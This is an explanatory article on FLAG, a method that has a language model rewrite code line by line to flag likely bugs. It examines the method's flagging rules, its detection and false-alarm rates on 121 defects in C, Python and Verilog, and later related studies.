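# FLAG: finding suspicious lines of code by having a language model rewrite them

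## What is FLAG, and what problem was it meant to solve?

FLAG, short for "Finding Line Anomalies with Generative AI", is a method for locating bugs in source code. A large language model regenerates a file one line at a time, and software compares each generated line with the programmer's original. Where the two differ in certain ways, the software marks the original line for a person to inspect. Ahmad, Tan and colleagues introduced the method in *FLAG* in June 2023 and tested it on 121 known bugs in three programming languages. Baleegh Ahmad and Ramesh Karri worked at New York University, Benjamin Tan at the University of Calgary and Hammond Pearce at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. A journal version, which UNSW's *Select Publications* dates to 2025, concentrates on code for hardware.

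### Why the faulty line is hard to find

Ahmad and colleagues define a bug as a discrepancy between what a developer intended and what they wrote. A compiler has only the written code to work from, so it can accept a program that does the wrong thing. Bugs are also sparse, and the paper cites an estimate of 0.5 to 25 per 1,000 lines of industrial code. A careful reader can check a program of 15 lines, but real files are much longer. In *Bugs Begin, Bugs Begone*, a talk on language models and code security, Pearce (2023) showed a vulnerability on line 994 of a 9,102-line file.

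The FLAG paper's own example is much smaller. A C function takes an array, its size and an index, and returns the element at that index. A comment in the function specifies that it should return -1 if the index is out of bounds. The next line is `if (index < size)`, which rejects an index that is too large but accepts a negative one. With a negative index, the program reads memory before the array. The function compiles and returns the right answer for every index a user would normally supply.

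Programmers have several kinds of tool for catching such errors, and each has prerequisites. A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so somebody must know what the code should do. A test of the array function with index 3 would pass, and only a negative index would expose the fault. Software can generate tests, but some of the code is never run by them, and they sometimes miss faults in the code they do run.

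Static analysis means checking code against rules without running it. Tools such as Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer and GitHub's CodeQL turn a program into a tree of its grammatical parts, or a graph of how data flows through it, and search for known bad patterns. A CodeQL rule might look for a way data could travel between two points that should not be connected. Experts have to write these rules, and the tools miss bugs that don't match any of them.

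Fuzzing needs a program that runs. A fuzzer feeds it random inputs and watches for crashes, often with the help of a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler inserts to catch illegal memory accesses. A sanitizer needs an input that triggers the bug, which a fuzzer may supply (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, *Lost at C*, 2022). Bugs found this way are generally real, and the developer gets an input that reproduces the failure.

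Hardware designers have fewer tools than software developers and more at stake. They describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the code specifies how a circuit stores, moves and transforms data. *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (Ahmad, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a circuit can't be patched once the chip is manufactured. In one of its examples, a lock bit should protect a register's contents, but a debugging signal overrides the lock.

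MITRE, an American non-profit, started the two public catalogues that give security bugs their names. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), begun in 1999, records individual vulnerabilities in real products. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), begun in 2006, lists nearly 1,000 kinds of weakness and now covers hardware too. The fault in the array function is an out-of-bounds read, listed as CWE-125. CVE-2018-19664 is a particular out-of-bounds read in version 2.0.1 of the image library libjpeg-turbo.

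### Language models and the work that led to FLAG

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are common strings of characters, about four characters long on average in the code models of the time. In an example from Sandoval and colleagues, a model given `int main(int argc, char *` would probably return `argv`, because C programs often continue that way. The software adds each new token to the input and repeats the prediction to produce a whole line or function.

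Each token the model produces has a probability, and FLAG uses its logarithm. A probability of 1 has a log probability of 0, and smaller probabilities give negative numbers. Suppose a generated line has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their natural logarithms are about -0.11, -0.22 and -0.69, and the average, about -0.34, is the log probability of the line. A value nearer zero means the model was more confident in the line it generated. It does not measure how improbable the programmer's line is.

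Pearce's group turned to finding bugs after studying the bugs that language models write. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, 89 unfinished programs in which a security weakness was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In *Lost at C*, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with an assistant and some without. The assisted students produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others.

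The group then turned to repair. In *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*, Pearce, Tan and colleagues (2021) asked several models to replace faulty code without any training for the task. Between them, the models fixed every synthetic and hand-made case. They also produced patches that passed the tests for eight of 12 vulnerabilities from real software, though Pearce lowered that count to six in a talk, after people had read the patches.

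All of this repair work started with a known bug. The software experiments used reports from existing security tools, and the hardware repair paper of February 2023 lists "repair only (assumes location)" as a difference from CirFix, an earlier tool that also tries to locate the fault. FLAG, four months later, was an attempt to find the bugs. In an August 2023 talk, Pearce still listed better "finding+fixing" among the open questions. According to UNSW's *CSE academic lands prestigious Google Research Scholar Program award* (2025), he has since won Google funding to build AI agents that look for flaws in chip designs before manufacture.

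### The anomaly argument

FLAG assumes that nearly every line of a file is correct, which makes the file good evidence of what its programmer meant it to do. Comments add to that evidence because they describe the intended behaviour in ordinary language. Static analysis tools often ignore comments because they don't affect what a program does, but a language model processes them along with the code.

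A language model produces likely continuations of its input, so when the input is mostly correct code with an accurate comment, the continuation should be the line the programmer meant to write. If the programmer's actual line is different, the programmer may have made a mistake. In the array example, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo received the file up to the faulty check and generated `if (index >= 0 && index < size) {`. The programmer had left out `index >= 0`, and the model added it without being told that negative indexes were a problem.

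An older study, *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), gives the general idea some support. It used a statistical language model to examine bugs and their fixes in ten Java projects. Buggy code tended to be less predictable than other code, and became more predictable once fixed. Inspecting the least predictable lines first was about as efficient as using PMD and FindBugs, two well-known static analysis tools. However, that study scored the programmer's own lines, whereas FLAG has a model write a replacement and compares it with the original.

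A difference alone is weak evidence, because most lines can be written correctly in many ways. A model may pick another variable name or put a space somewhere else. FLAG therefore applies flagging rules based on how much the two lines differ, whether a comment is nearby and, for one of the two models, the log probability.

The argument also rests on two assumptions. One is that bugs are rare, both in software at large and in the text the model receives. In a test Pearce describes in his talk, his group gave Copilot the same database task with either good or bad example code in the file. None of the 18 valid completions was vulnerable when the example code was good, but 17 of 18 were when it was bad. So if a programmer makes the same mistake throughout a file, the model may repeat it, and FLAG would find nothing unusual.

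The other assumption, that the model does not share the programmer's mistake, looks less likely to hold. Models learn from public code, including its bugs, and they generate the most likely continuation, which may not be the best one. Sandoval and colleagues give the example of MD5, a method for scrambling passwords that attackers can now break. Models still suggest it because old code that uses it is still online. In the Copilot experiments, the top suggestion was vulnerable in 39% of the scenarios. This figure is relevant because FLAG asks for a single most likely line, but it is probably too high for ordinary code because the researchers chose scenarios prone to weaknesses.

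The assumption failed in some of FLAG's own tests. For 11 of the 121 bugs, eight of them functional errors in Verilog, both models reproduced the faulty line exactly under both prompting methods. When the rewritten line is identical to the original, FLAG has no difference to detect, so no adjustment of its rules can recover the bug.

### What the authors claimed for the method

Ahmad and colleagues present FLAG as a way to find suspicious code without first writing the tests, rules or security properties that other tools require. This matters most for security, where writing such checks takes time and expertise and the set is never complete. FLAG does avoid that setup, but it leaves the developer more work afterwards. Unlike a fuzzer, which produces an input that makes the program fail, FLAG gives the developer a line and an alternative, and a person still has to work out whether anything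 is wrong.

The authors also describe the method as independent of programming language, and they tested it on C, Python and Verilog. The same text comparison works in all three, but its usefulness depends on how well the model writes each language, which varies. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2026), Pearce said that models have considerably less hardware material to learn from and often make mistakes with it.

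The third claim is that FLAG works on code that is incomplete or does not compile, because the model needs only text and nothing in the procedure runs the program. A developer could check a half-written file, when fuzzing is impossible and many static tools will not work. This may be the most attractive of the three properties for chip designers, because finding bugs late is so expensive for them.

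### Detection rate and false positive rate

The paper evaluates FLAG on defects, which are known bugs at known lines of the test files. The detection rate is the share of defects whose line FLAG flagged. The paper defines the false positive rate as the number of wrongly flagged lines divided by the total number of lines in the files.

In an invented example, four 100-line files each contain one defect. FLAG flags 51 lines, and three of them are defects. The detection rate is 3 out of 4, or 75%. The other 48 flagged lines are false alarms, so the false positive rate is 48 out of 400, or 12%.

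A rate of 12% produces many false alarms because it applies to every line in the files, and almost every line is correct. The developer in this example reads 51 lines to find three bugs, or 17 lines per bug. Reading all 400 lines would find all four bugs, at 100 lines per bug. Picking 51 lines at random would find about half a bug on average. The real figures were similar. Under the flagging rule that the authors recommend, the best single combination of model and prompting mode caught 90 of the 121 defects, and the authors put the code left to inspect at 12–17% of the source. Together, the four combinations they tried caught 101 defects.

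## How does FLAG decide which lines to flag?

FLAG works through a file from top to bottom. For each line, it builds a prompt from the surrounding code, has a language model generate a replacement, measures how the replacement differs from the original, and applies a rule to decide whether to flag the original. Ahmad and colleagues tried three rules. The loosest caught 84 of the 121 defects on average, and the strictest caught about 51.

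### Generating the replacement line

The user first chooses a line to start from, normally below the opening comments and declarations, so that the model has some context. In the paper's experiments, FLAG started from the top of the file instead when a known defect was among the declarations. A developer looking for an unknown bug wouldn't know when to make that exception.

The prompt contains up to 50 lines from before the target line and, in one prompting mode, up to 50 lines from after it. These limits are meant to keep the prompt short enough for the models to accept, so in a long file the model may not see a relevant declaration or comment. All the lines come from the programmer's file, so a poor replacement for line 11 doesn't affect the replacement for line 12. However, a bug in the original line 11 stays in the prompt for line 12.

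Ahmad and colleagues used two OpenAI models. One was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had optimised for completing code and which could also fill a gap between two pieces of text. The other was gpt-3.5-turbo, a more general model that follows instructions. Each model ran in two prompting modes, which makes four configurations:

| Model | Prompting mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | auto-complete | Lines before the target |
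| code-davinci-002 | insertion | Lines before and after the target |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | auto-complete | Lines before the target |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | instructed-complete | Lines before the target and an instruction to complete the next line of code |

FLAG sets the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, so the model always picks the most probable next token. Generation stops at the end of the line or after 150 tokens. If the model returns nothing, or writes a comment where the original has code, FLAG tries again, up to three attempts in all, and adds the first few characters of the original line to the prompt as a hint. The hint makes a usable answer more likely, but any mistake in those characters becomes part of the prompt.

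Because FLAG sends the model a separate request for almost every line, a file of several thousand lines could take about an hour to check, although files of about 100 lines took under a minute. Ahmad and colleagues suggest checking only the security-sensitive parts of a long file, such as `if` conditions and the code they control.

### Measuring the difference

FLAG removes spaces from the ends of both lines and separates the code from any comment beside it. It then calculates the edit distance between the two pieces of code. This distance counts character edits regardless of their meaning, so changing `<` to `<=` and renaming a variable from `i` to `j` each count as one edit.

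The distance from comment is the number of lines back to the nearest earlier comment. It is 0 if the line has its own comment and undefined if no comment precedes it. FLAG also records the log probability of the generated line for code-davinci-002, but not for gpt-3.5-turbo, because OpenAI's public interface did not supply it.

When the original line is a comment, FLAG compares it with the generated comment using BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). The three flagging rules apply only to code and don't use BLEU.

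### The three flagging rules

With *d* for the edit distance and *c* for the distance from comment, the rules are:

- Basic rule: 0 < *d* ≤ 10
- Extended rule: 0 < *d*, and either *d* ≤ 20 or 0 < *c* < 10
- Filtered rule: the extended rule, minus any line that fails one of three further checks

FLAG mainly flags a line when the model's version differs from it slightly. It never flags a line that the model reproduced exactly. If the two lines are very different, the model has probably written a different statement. The authors assume that a faulty line usually looks much like its corrected version, so they set an upper limit on the edit distance.

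The extended rule makes an exception to its upper limit near comments. It allows larger differences there, on the expectation that a nearby comment will steer the model towards relevant code. If a comment appears every few lines, this exception almost cancels the limit, and FLAG will flag nearly every line that the model writes differently. The limit also has no effect on short lines, because two lines of 20 characters or fewer can never be more than 20 edits apart.

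The filtered rule, which Ahmad and colleagues recommend, drops a line if:

- the two versions differ only in their spacing;
- the original line contains only a keyword; or
- the log probability of the generated line is below -0.5.

A line scores -0.5 if the model gave each of its tokens a probability of about 61%. Low confidence can cancel a flag but not cause one. FLAG had to leave this check out for gpt-3.5-turbo.

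The authors reason that a keyword alone can't be a bug, but their results cast some doubt on the spacing and keyword checks. With gpt-3.5-turbo, only those two checks could remove a flag, and they removed the flags on three real defects in each prompting mode. One of the test bugs is a missing space in a program's printed output, and the spacing check would discard a replacement that only added the missing space.

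### The array example, row by row

The paper gives the results of running gpt-3.5-turbo in auto-complete mode on the array function that lacks a check for negative indexes. The last column below applies the filtered rule as the paper prints it.

| Original code | Generated code | Edit distance | Distance from comment | Flagged in the paper? | Flagged by the printed rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
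| `printf` line with array size `7` | Size given as `sizeof(id_sequence)/sizeof(int)` | 67 | 6 | No | Yes |
| `return 0;` | Identical | 0 | 7 | No | No |
| `}` | Identical | 0 | 8 | No | No |
| First line of the array function | Different spacing | 1 | 10 | No | No |
| `if(index <size) {` | `if (index >= 0 && index <size) {` | 15 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| `return array[index];` | Identical | 0 | 2 | No | No |
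| `}` | `} else {` | 7 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| `}` | `else {` | 6 | 5 | No | Yes |

The faulty line is the `if` statement. Inserting the missing check takes 14 edits, and adding a space after `if` takes one more. The basic rule would have missed the bug because 15 edits is too many, but the total is within the extended rule's limit of 20. None of the filter's checks removes the line.

The other flagged line is a false alarm. The model wrote `} else {` where the programmer had only closed the block. This is a difference of style, because the line above already returns from the function. The extended rule would flag the first line of the function for one edit, but the filter excludes it because that edit is only a space.

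The paper's table leaves two lines unflagged that the printed rule should flag. The `printf` line is 67 edits from its replacement, far over the limit, but it is only six lines below a comment, so the exception should apply, and no filter check should remove it. The final brace, with six edits, is well within the limit. The total given in the text is also only two flagged lines.

If FLAG had required both a small difference and a nearby comment, it would have skipped the `printf` line but still flagged the final brace. The rule that produced the table may therefore differ from the published formula. Other researchers should be able to check this using the code and model outputs, which the authors released as *Artifacts for "FLAG"* (2023).

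### How the rules performed

Each cell below gives the number of defects caught, out of 121, and the false positive rate.

| Configuration | Basic rule | Extended rule | Filtered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, auto-complete | 52 (0.075) | 81 (0.138) | 76 (0.121) |
| code-davinci-002, insertion | 72 (0.145) | 82 (0.162) | 78 (0.141) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, auto-complete | 42 (0.099) | 93 (0.210) | 90 (0.181) |
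| gpt-3.5-turbo, instructed-complete | 39 (0.105) | 80 (0.210) | 77 (0.172) |
| Average | 51 (0.106) | 84 (0.180) | 80 (0.154) |

At the average rates, a 1,000-line file would have 106 false alarms under the basic rule, 180 under the extended rule and 154 under the filtered rule. Compared with the extended rule, the filtered rule raises 26 fewer false alarms per 1,000 lines but misses about four more of the 121 defects.

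The choice of rule also affects which model catches more defects. In auto-complete mode, gpt-3.5-turbo caught fewer defects than code-davinci-002 under the basic rule and more under the other two. Its count rose from 42 to 93 when FLAG used a looser rule, so many of its replacements for faulty lines evidently differed from the originals by more than ten characters.

One defect the filter dropped was in a Python program that greets a web user by name. The original line inserts the name into the page unchecked, so an attacker could supply a malicious script instead. The model wrote the greeting differently, with a log probability of -0.6. The extended rule flags the line, but the filter drops it because of the low confidence. The model's version also inserts the name unchecked, so it has the same weakness. Flagging the right line counts as a detection even when the suggested replacement is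 no safer, as can happen with FLAG.

### Choosing the limits

The extended rule raises the edit limit from 10 to 20 and adds the exception for comments, so the averages don't show the effect of each change separately. Ahmad and colleagues also tried many combinations of limits with code-davinci-002 in auto-complete mode. Changing the edit limit had a much larger effect than changing the comment limit by the same amount.

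The basic rule, with a limit of 10 edits, caught 52 defects at a false positive rate of 0.075. With a limit of 5 edits and an exception for lines fewer than 10 lines below a comment, FLAG caught 58 at a rate of 0.07. This slight improvement is some evidence for the exception, but the paper does not specify whether these trials included the filter, which could account for part of the gain.

The authors considered edit limits between 10 and 30 reasonable, because above some point false alarms grow faster than detections. Their figures suggest that the higher end of that range, or even a higher limit, may be worthwhile. When they extended the trials to a limit of 50 edits, FLAG found at most 90 defects, at a false-alarm rate of 0.14, compared with 76 at 0.121 under the recommended rule. The 14 extra defects added roughly as many false alarms per defect as the first 76 had. The result also matches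 gpt-3.5-turbo's best count under the recommended rule, with fewer false alarms, and it weakens the case for ignoring large differences.

No limit is right for every user, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting from the number of false alarms a developer will tolerate. They tried the limits on the same 121 defects they used to evaluate FLAG, so a setting that works well on those defects may do worse on new code.

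### Later lines and instructions

The authors expected insertion mode to help because it lets the model use the code on both sides of the target. Under the filtered rule, it caught 78 defects, compared with 76 for auto-complete, but its false positive rate was about a sixth higher. They concluded that the gain was probably not worth the extra false positives.

Leaving auto-complete mode appears to help much more under the basic rule, where FLAG found 72 defects instead of 52, but the false positive rate almost doubled, from 0.075 to 0.145. Keeping auto-complete mode and switching to the extended rule worked better, finding 81 defects with a false positive rate of 0.138.

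The instruction for gpt-3.5-turbo was meant to make it write code instead of explaining it. Under the filtered rule, the number of defects FLAG found fell from 90 to 77, while the false positive rate fell only from 0.181 to 0.172. The paper does not explain the drop in defects found.

### Do nearby comments help?

For code-davinci-002 in auto-complete mode, correctly flagged lines were on average 18.4 lines below the nearest comment, while wrongly flagged lines were on average 327.9 lines below. These averages leave out lines with no comment before them. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that FLAG classifies lines better when they are close to a comment.

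Long files could produce much of this gap even if comments made no difference. Only a file with more than 300 lines can have a line 300 lines below a comment, and long files produce most of the false alarms because they contain most of the lines. Each file was included in the test because of one known defect, regardless of length, so short files supply a large share of the correct flags.

Among the security files, the 13 C files average 1,426 lines and the 12 Python files average 17. At the reported rates for this configuration, the C files would produce roughly 1,800 false alarms and the Python files about 20. Yet FLAG caught four defects in the C files and seven in the Python files.

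The spread of the distances also suggests that a few long files raised the average. The standard deviation for false alarms was 632.1 lines, nearly twice their average distance, which is typical when a few values are very large. Most flagged lines, whether flagged correctly or not, were close to a comment.

Comparing whole files gives somewhat better evidence that comments help. FLAG was more likely to catch the defect in files that were shorter, had more comments or had code closer to comments. Shorter files tend to have code closer to comments, but they also have less room for comments, so file length does not easily explain why the number of comments mattered. Some comments in the test were unusually informative, because the researchers gave 30 student programs in C opening comments that described what the program should do.

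Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether the model's code was more trustworthy when it followed a comment the model had predicted well. The previous comment's BLEU score averaged 0.407 for correct flags and 0.473 for false alarms, so a well-predicted comment did not indicate that a flag was right. Deleting the comments from the files and running FLAG again would be a more direct test, but the 2023 paper reports no such experiment.

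## How many bugs did it find, and at what cost in false alarms?

Ahmad and colleagues ran all four configurations of FLAG on the same 121 defects, 43 in C, 34 in Python and 44 in Verilog. Thirty-five of the defects are security weaknesses, and the other 86 are functional errors, which make a program or circuit do the wrong thing. The results varied widely with the kind of code. The best configuration caught almost every weakness in a set of short Python programs but fewer than half of the bugs from real Python projects.

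### Where the defects came from

Of the 13 security defects in C, eight are real vulnerabilities in image-processing software such as LibTIFF, and five are textbook weaknesses, such as using memory after the program has released it. The 30 functional defects in C come from student assignments in an introductory programming course. The researchers picked submissions with a clearly identifiable bug, such as a wrong formula or loop condition.

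The 12 Python security defects come from programs that GitHub Copilot completed insecurely in the group's earlier experiments. The 22 functional defects come from BugsInPy, a public collection of bugs that developers had fixed in open-source projects, including the machine-learning library Keras and the video downloader youtube-dl.

Researchers created most of the Verilog defects on purpose. Ten are security weaknesses: four in small modules modelled on MITRE's examples, three in the open-source chip design OpenTitan and three in a design from a bug-hunting contest. The 34 functional errors were used to test the repair tool CirFix. Its developers introduced them into circuits ranging from a 4-bit counter to a memory controller, for example by negating a condition or swapping the two branches of an `if` statement.

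Only a quarter of the bugs, the eight C vulnerabilities and the 22 from BugsInPy, are mistakes that developers made and later fixed in real software. The authors also knew in advance that every file contained a bug and where it was. The paper reports no previously unknown bugs.

### Results for each configuration

The table shows the results under the filtered rule. The last two columns apply each configuration's overall rates to a 100-line file with one defect.

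| Configuration | Defects caught | False positive rate | Expected flagged lines | Share of flagged lines that are the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, auto-complete | 76 (63%) | 0.121 | 12.7 | 4.9% |
| code-davinci-002, insertion | 78 (64%) | 0.141 | 14.7 | 4.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, auto-complete | 90 (74%) | 0.181 | 18.8 | 3.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instructed-complete | 77 (64%) | 0.172 | 17.8 | 3.6% |

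In a 100-line file with one buggy line, the configuration that detected the most bugs would flag about 18 correct lines and have a 74% chance of flagging the bug. Picking 19 lines at random would include the bug 19% of the time. Across the four configurations, FLAG is 3.6 to 4.9 times as likely to catch the bug as a random choice of the same number of lines.

One defect in 100 lines is fairly dense. Estimates for industrial code go up to 25 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that density, a developer using the configuration that detected the most bugs would read about 11 flagged lines for each bug caught. At the lowest estimated density, the developer would read nearly 490.

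The actual false positive rate could be slightly lower than the reported one. The authors counted every flagged line outside the known defect as a false alarm, and the paper does not mention anyone checking those lines for other bugs.

### The claim of 101 defects and 12–17% of the code

According to the paper's abstract, FLAG identified 101 of the defects and reduced the code to inspect to 12–17% of the source. These two figures describe different ways of using FLAG, because the 101 defects are those that at least one of the four configurations caught, while the percentages are false positive rates of single configurations.

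To catch all 101 bugs, a developer would have to run all four configurations and read every line that any of them flagged. The paper does not report how many lines that is. It must be at least 18.1% of the code, because the pooled list includes every false alarm from gpt-3.5-turbo in auto-complete mode. It could be as much as 61.5% if no two configurations raised the same false alarm, but it is probably well below that, since the configurations are likely to wrongly flag many of the same lines. Anyone with the model outputs in *Artifacts for "FLAG"* should be able to calculate the figure.

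The range of 12–17% also leaves out the configuration that found the most bugs, gpt-3.5-turbo in auto-complete mode. The paper's discussion gives false positive rates of 0.121 to 0.172, but its results table lists 0.181 for this configuration. It found 90 defects and wrongly flagged 18% of lines, while another configuration found 76 and wrongly flagged 12%.

Pooling the results of four runs adds only 11 defects to the 90 that the best configuration caught alone, and each run can take about an hour on a long file. The FLAG paper lists combining several models as an idea for future work.

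### Short programs and real software

The next table breaks down the results of gpt-3.5-turbo in auto-complete mode, again under the filtered rule.

| Material | Defects caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python security programs | 11 of 12 | 0.189 |
| Functional errors inserted in Verilog | 29 of 34 | 0.251 |
| Students' C assignments | 25 of 30 | 0.219 |
| Verilog security weaknesses | 8 of 10 | 0.318 |
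| Textbook C weaknesses | 3 of 5 | 0.256 |
| Real C vulnerabilities | 4 of 8 | 0.137 |
| Real Python bugs | 10 of 22 | 0.176 |

FLAG caught 14 of 30 defects (47%) in the two sets from real software and 76 of 91 (84%) in the rest. The groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the other three configurations show the same gap.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest two reasons why the short Python programs were easier. The programs average 17 lines, so the prompt could include all the code before the bug. In a long file it can't, because FLAG includes at most 50 preceding lines. The group had also written the programs to study security weaknesses, so they contain little unrelated code.

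File length affects the developer's workload even more. The 12 Python programs have about 204 lines in total. FLAG would flag about 50 of those lines and catch 11 bugs, or between four and five flagged lines per bug. The 13 C security files have about 18,500 lines in total, nearly all in the eight files with real vulnerabilities. At a false positive rate of 0.137, FLAG would raise about 2,500 false alarms in those eight files for four bugs, or more than 600 false alarms per bug.

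FLAG improved on a random choice of lines by about as much for the real vulnerabilities (3.6 times) as for the short programs (3.8 times), although the vulnerabilities were in long C files with far more lines to search. For the real Python bugs, the improvement was only 2.6 times.

The paper concludes that FLAG worked best on C and worst on Python, but the mix of material also affects this comparison. Student assignments account for 30 of the 43 C defects, whereas 22 of the 34 Python defects come from real projects. The paper acknowledges that the real projects probably explain the poor result for Python, so the ranking may have little to do with the languages themselves.

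The paper describes FLAG as only marginally better at finding functional errors than security weaknesses, with average detection rates of 68.9% and 67.6%. It excludes the eight real C vulnerabilities from the second figure on the grounds that their files are so long that they would distort the averages. That is a good reason to exclude them from a false positive rate, which counts lines, but not from a detection rate, which counts bugs. With those eight included, the average detection rate for security weaknesses falls to 60%.

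### Bugs that the models repeated

No configuration caught the remaining 20 defects. FLAG can miss a bug because the model's line is too different from the original, because the filter removes the flag, or because the model writes the faulty line again. Ahmad and colleagues counted 11 defects that all four configurations repeated exactly. Eight were functional errors in Verilog, two were C security defects and one was a real Python bug.

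The count of eight Verilog defects repeated exactly is hard to reconcile with the results table. Under the extended rule, gpt-3.5-turbo in auto-complete mode caught 30 of the 34 functional errors in Verilog, so it can have repeated at most four of them exactly. Perhaps some defects cover several lines, and the model repeated one faulty line but changed another. If so, exact repetition made at most seven of the 121 defects impossible to catch.

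Even a count of seven or 11 would understate the problem for a developer who runs FLAG once, because it includes only defects that all four configurations repeated. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) measured how often a single model repeats bugs, using a much larger set. It tested Codex, the model family that includes code-davinci-002, on 16,899 Java bugs that developers had fixed by changing one statement. When asked to continue the code from just before the faulty statement, the model reproduced the bug in 26% of cases and wrote the developers' fix in 13%. In the other 60%, its code matched neither.

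Log probabilities would not have helped identify the repeated bugs, because Codex's confidence was about the same for bugs as for fixes. Its confidence was lower for code that matched neither. Jesse and colleagues found that most of this code was wrong, which gives some support to FLAG's practice of ignoring low-confidence replacements.

Jesse and colleagues also tested the effect of comments. They used a second model to write a comment from the corrected code and inserted it before the faulty statement. Codex then produced 5,149 fixes instead of 2,267, but exact copies of the bug also rose, from 4,452 to 5,329. When the comment described the buggy code instead, copies rose to 6,072. A good comment can therefore help the model write the right line, but any comment may also make it more likely to repeat the programmer's mistake.

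### When the replacement is also wrong

FLAG can flag a faulty line even when the model has not detected the bug. In the Python program that greets a web user by name, the original line is vulnerable to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), and so is code-davinci-002's version. The two lines differ only in how they insert the name, with Python's `%` operator in the original and `+` in the model's version.

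The extended rule flagged the line because of this difference, which has nothing to do with security. Ahmad and colleagues present the case as a real detection that the filter lost, and do not comment on the shared weakness. A developer who compared the two lines might well dismiss the difference as stylistic.

The paper doesn't report how many replacements corrected the bug, so we can't tell from the detection rate how often the model wrote the right code. The Java results suggest that correct replacements could be a minority. When Codex wrote something other than the original bug, its code matched the developers' fix only 18% of the time. Jesse and colleagues examined a sample of 401 completions that matched neither version and judged 90% to be incorrect and about 5% to be equivalent to the fix. The share of fixes is probably higher among the lines that FLAG flags, because its rules favour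 small differences and these fixes are small.

An accidental flag can still be useful if it makes a developer look at the right line. But it is weaker evidence for FLAG's premise that the model's line differs because the model has written what the programmer intended.

### Is chance a fair comparison?

The main text of the FLAG paper compares the method only with random guessing. For code-davinci-002 in auto-complete mode, the paper plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at different edit limits. Flagging lines at random would make the two rates about equal, but FLAG's detection rate was consistently higher than its false positive rate.

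Random choice is a weak baseline, partly because it selects many lines that are unlikely to contain a bug. A model can easily reproduce a closing brace or `return 0;`, so FLAG usually skips such lines. Some of its advantage over chance could come from skipping routine code, which a much simpler program could also do. Comparing FLAG with a static analysis tool would have been more informative. CodeQL was an obvious candidate, since three of the five textbook C weaknesses came from its examples.

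Guo, Ye and colleagues later took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and had several models continue the code from just before each faulty line (*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 2025). They repeated the test on correct lines with a similar structure, from the same file where possible. The table shows how often each OpenAI model wrote a line that differed from the original.

| Model | Differed from the faulty line | Differed from the ordinary line |
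|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 66% |

GPT-3.5 was about 1.5 times as likely to change a faulty line as an ordinary one, which supports FLAG's basic idea, but it also changed more than half of the ordinary lines. GPT-4o changed ordinary lines almost as often as faulty ones. Guo and colleagues were studying code completion and did not apply FLAG's rules, which consider the size of each change and so might better separate faulty lines from ordinary ones.

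### Was the test code in the training data?

Many of FLAG's test files had been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. FLAG would catch more bugs if a model had memorised the corrected files and wrote the fixes, but would miss more if the model had memorised the faulty versions and repeated them. A model familiar with the rest of a file would also reproduce more of the correct lines, which would reduce false alarms.

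The best evidence concerns BugsInPy. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found 94% of its projects in the first version of The Stack, a large public set of training code, and 65% in later versions. A project's presence there does not prove that a model memorised a particular fix, so the researchers also tested whether models could predict short sequences from the corrected files. CodeGen, an older model, predicted 66% of the sequences from BugsInPy and 42% of those from new Python projects. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a newer model, predicted 38% and 41%, so it showed no such sign of familiarity.

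Ramos and colleagues consider the risk that models have memorised BugsInPy relatively low. Their method needs a model's probabilities for existing text, so they could not test closed models such as the two that FLAG used. If those two models had memorised the fixes, it did not help FLAG much, since no configuration caught more than 11 of the 22 bugs. Memorisation could still have reduced false alarms in the BugsInPy files.

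### The authors' case for FLAG

Ahmad and colleagues accept that FLAG is slow on long files and raises many false alarms. They respond mainly that it is meant to narrow a person's search, which it can do even if most of the lines it flags have no bugs. The results partly support this. A developer with time to read only a fifth of a file would find more bugs by reading the lines FLAG flags than by reading lines at random. But anyone who reads only the flagged lines will miss at least a quarter of the bugs, and at least half in code like the real Python projects.

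FLAG proposes reducing false alarms by judging whole regions of code, so that the tool could ignore a stretch where the model has little confidence. It also suggests replacing the fixed rules with a trained classifier, which would require many more known bugs than the 121 in the study.

They expect FLAG to improve as language models do, because better models write better code. This is plausible for false alarms, since a model that predicts correct lines more accurately will produce lines that differ from the programmer's less often. The effect on finding bugs is less certain, because a model could also become better at predicting common mistakes. In the Java experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 repeated 17% of the bugs exactly, GPT-4 11% and GPT-4o 28%.

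Those models are now old, and GPT-4o's figure on Defects4J may not carry over to bugs in new code. Guo and colleagues attribute the exact copies to memorised training data, and Ramos and colleagues found stronger signs of memorisation for Defects4J than for any other collection they tested. A fair test of the FLAG authors' expectation would need recent models and bugs that were not public when those models were trained.

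## How does FLAG compare with other ways of finding bugs with language models?

Older tools treated improbable code as suspect, or looked for code that contradicted its comments. FLAG combined the two ideas by having a model rewrite each line. Most later tools use the model differently, for example to choose what another program should check.

### Scoring the programmer's own line

Ahmad and colleagues count Bugram and EnSpec among FLAG's predecessors. Bugram uses an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each token is from the few tokens before it, and marks unlikely sequences as probable bugs. If a program almost always releases a lock after writing to a file, the one place where it doesn't would stand out.

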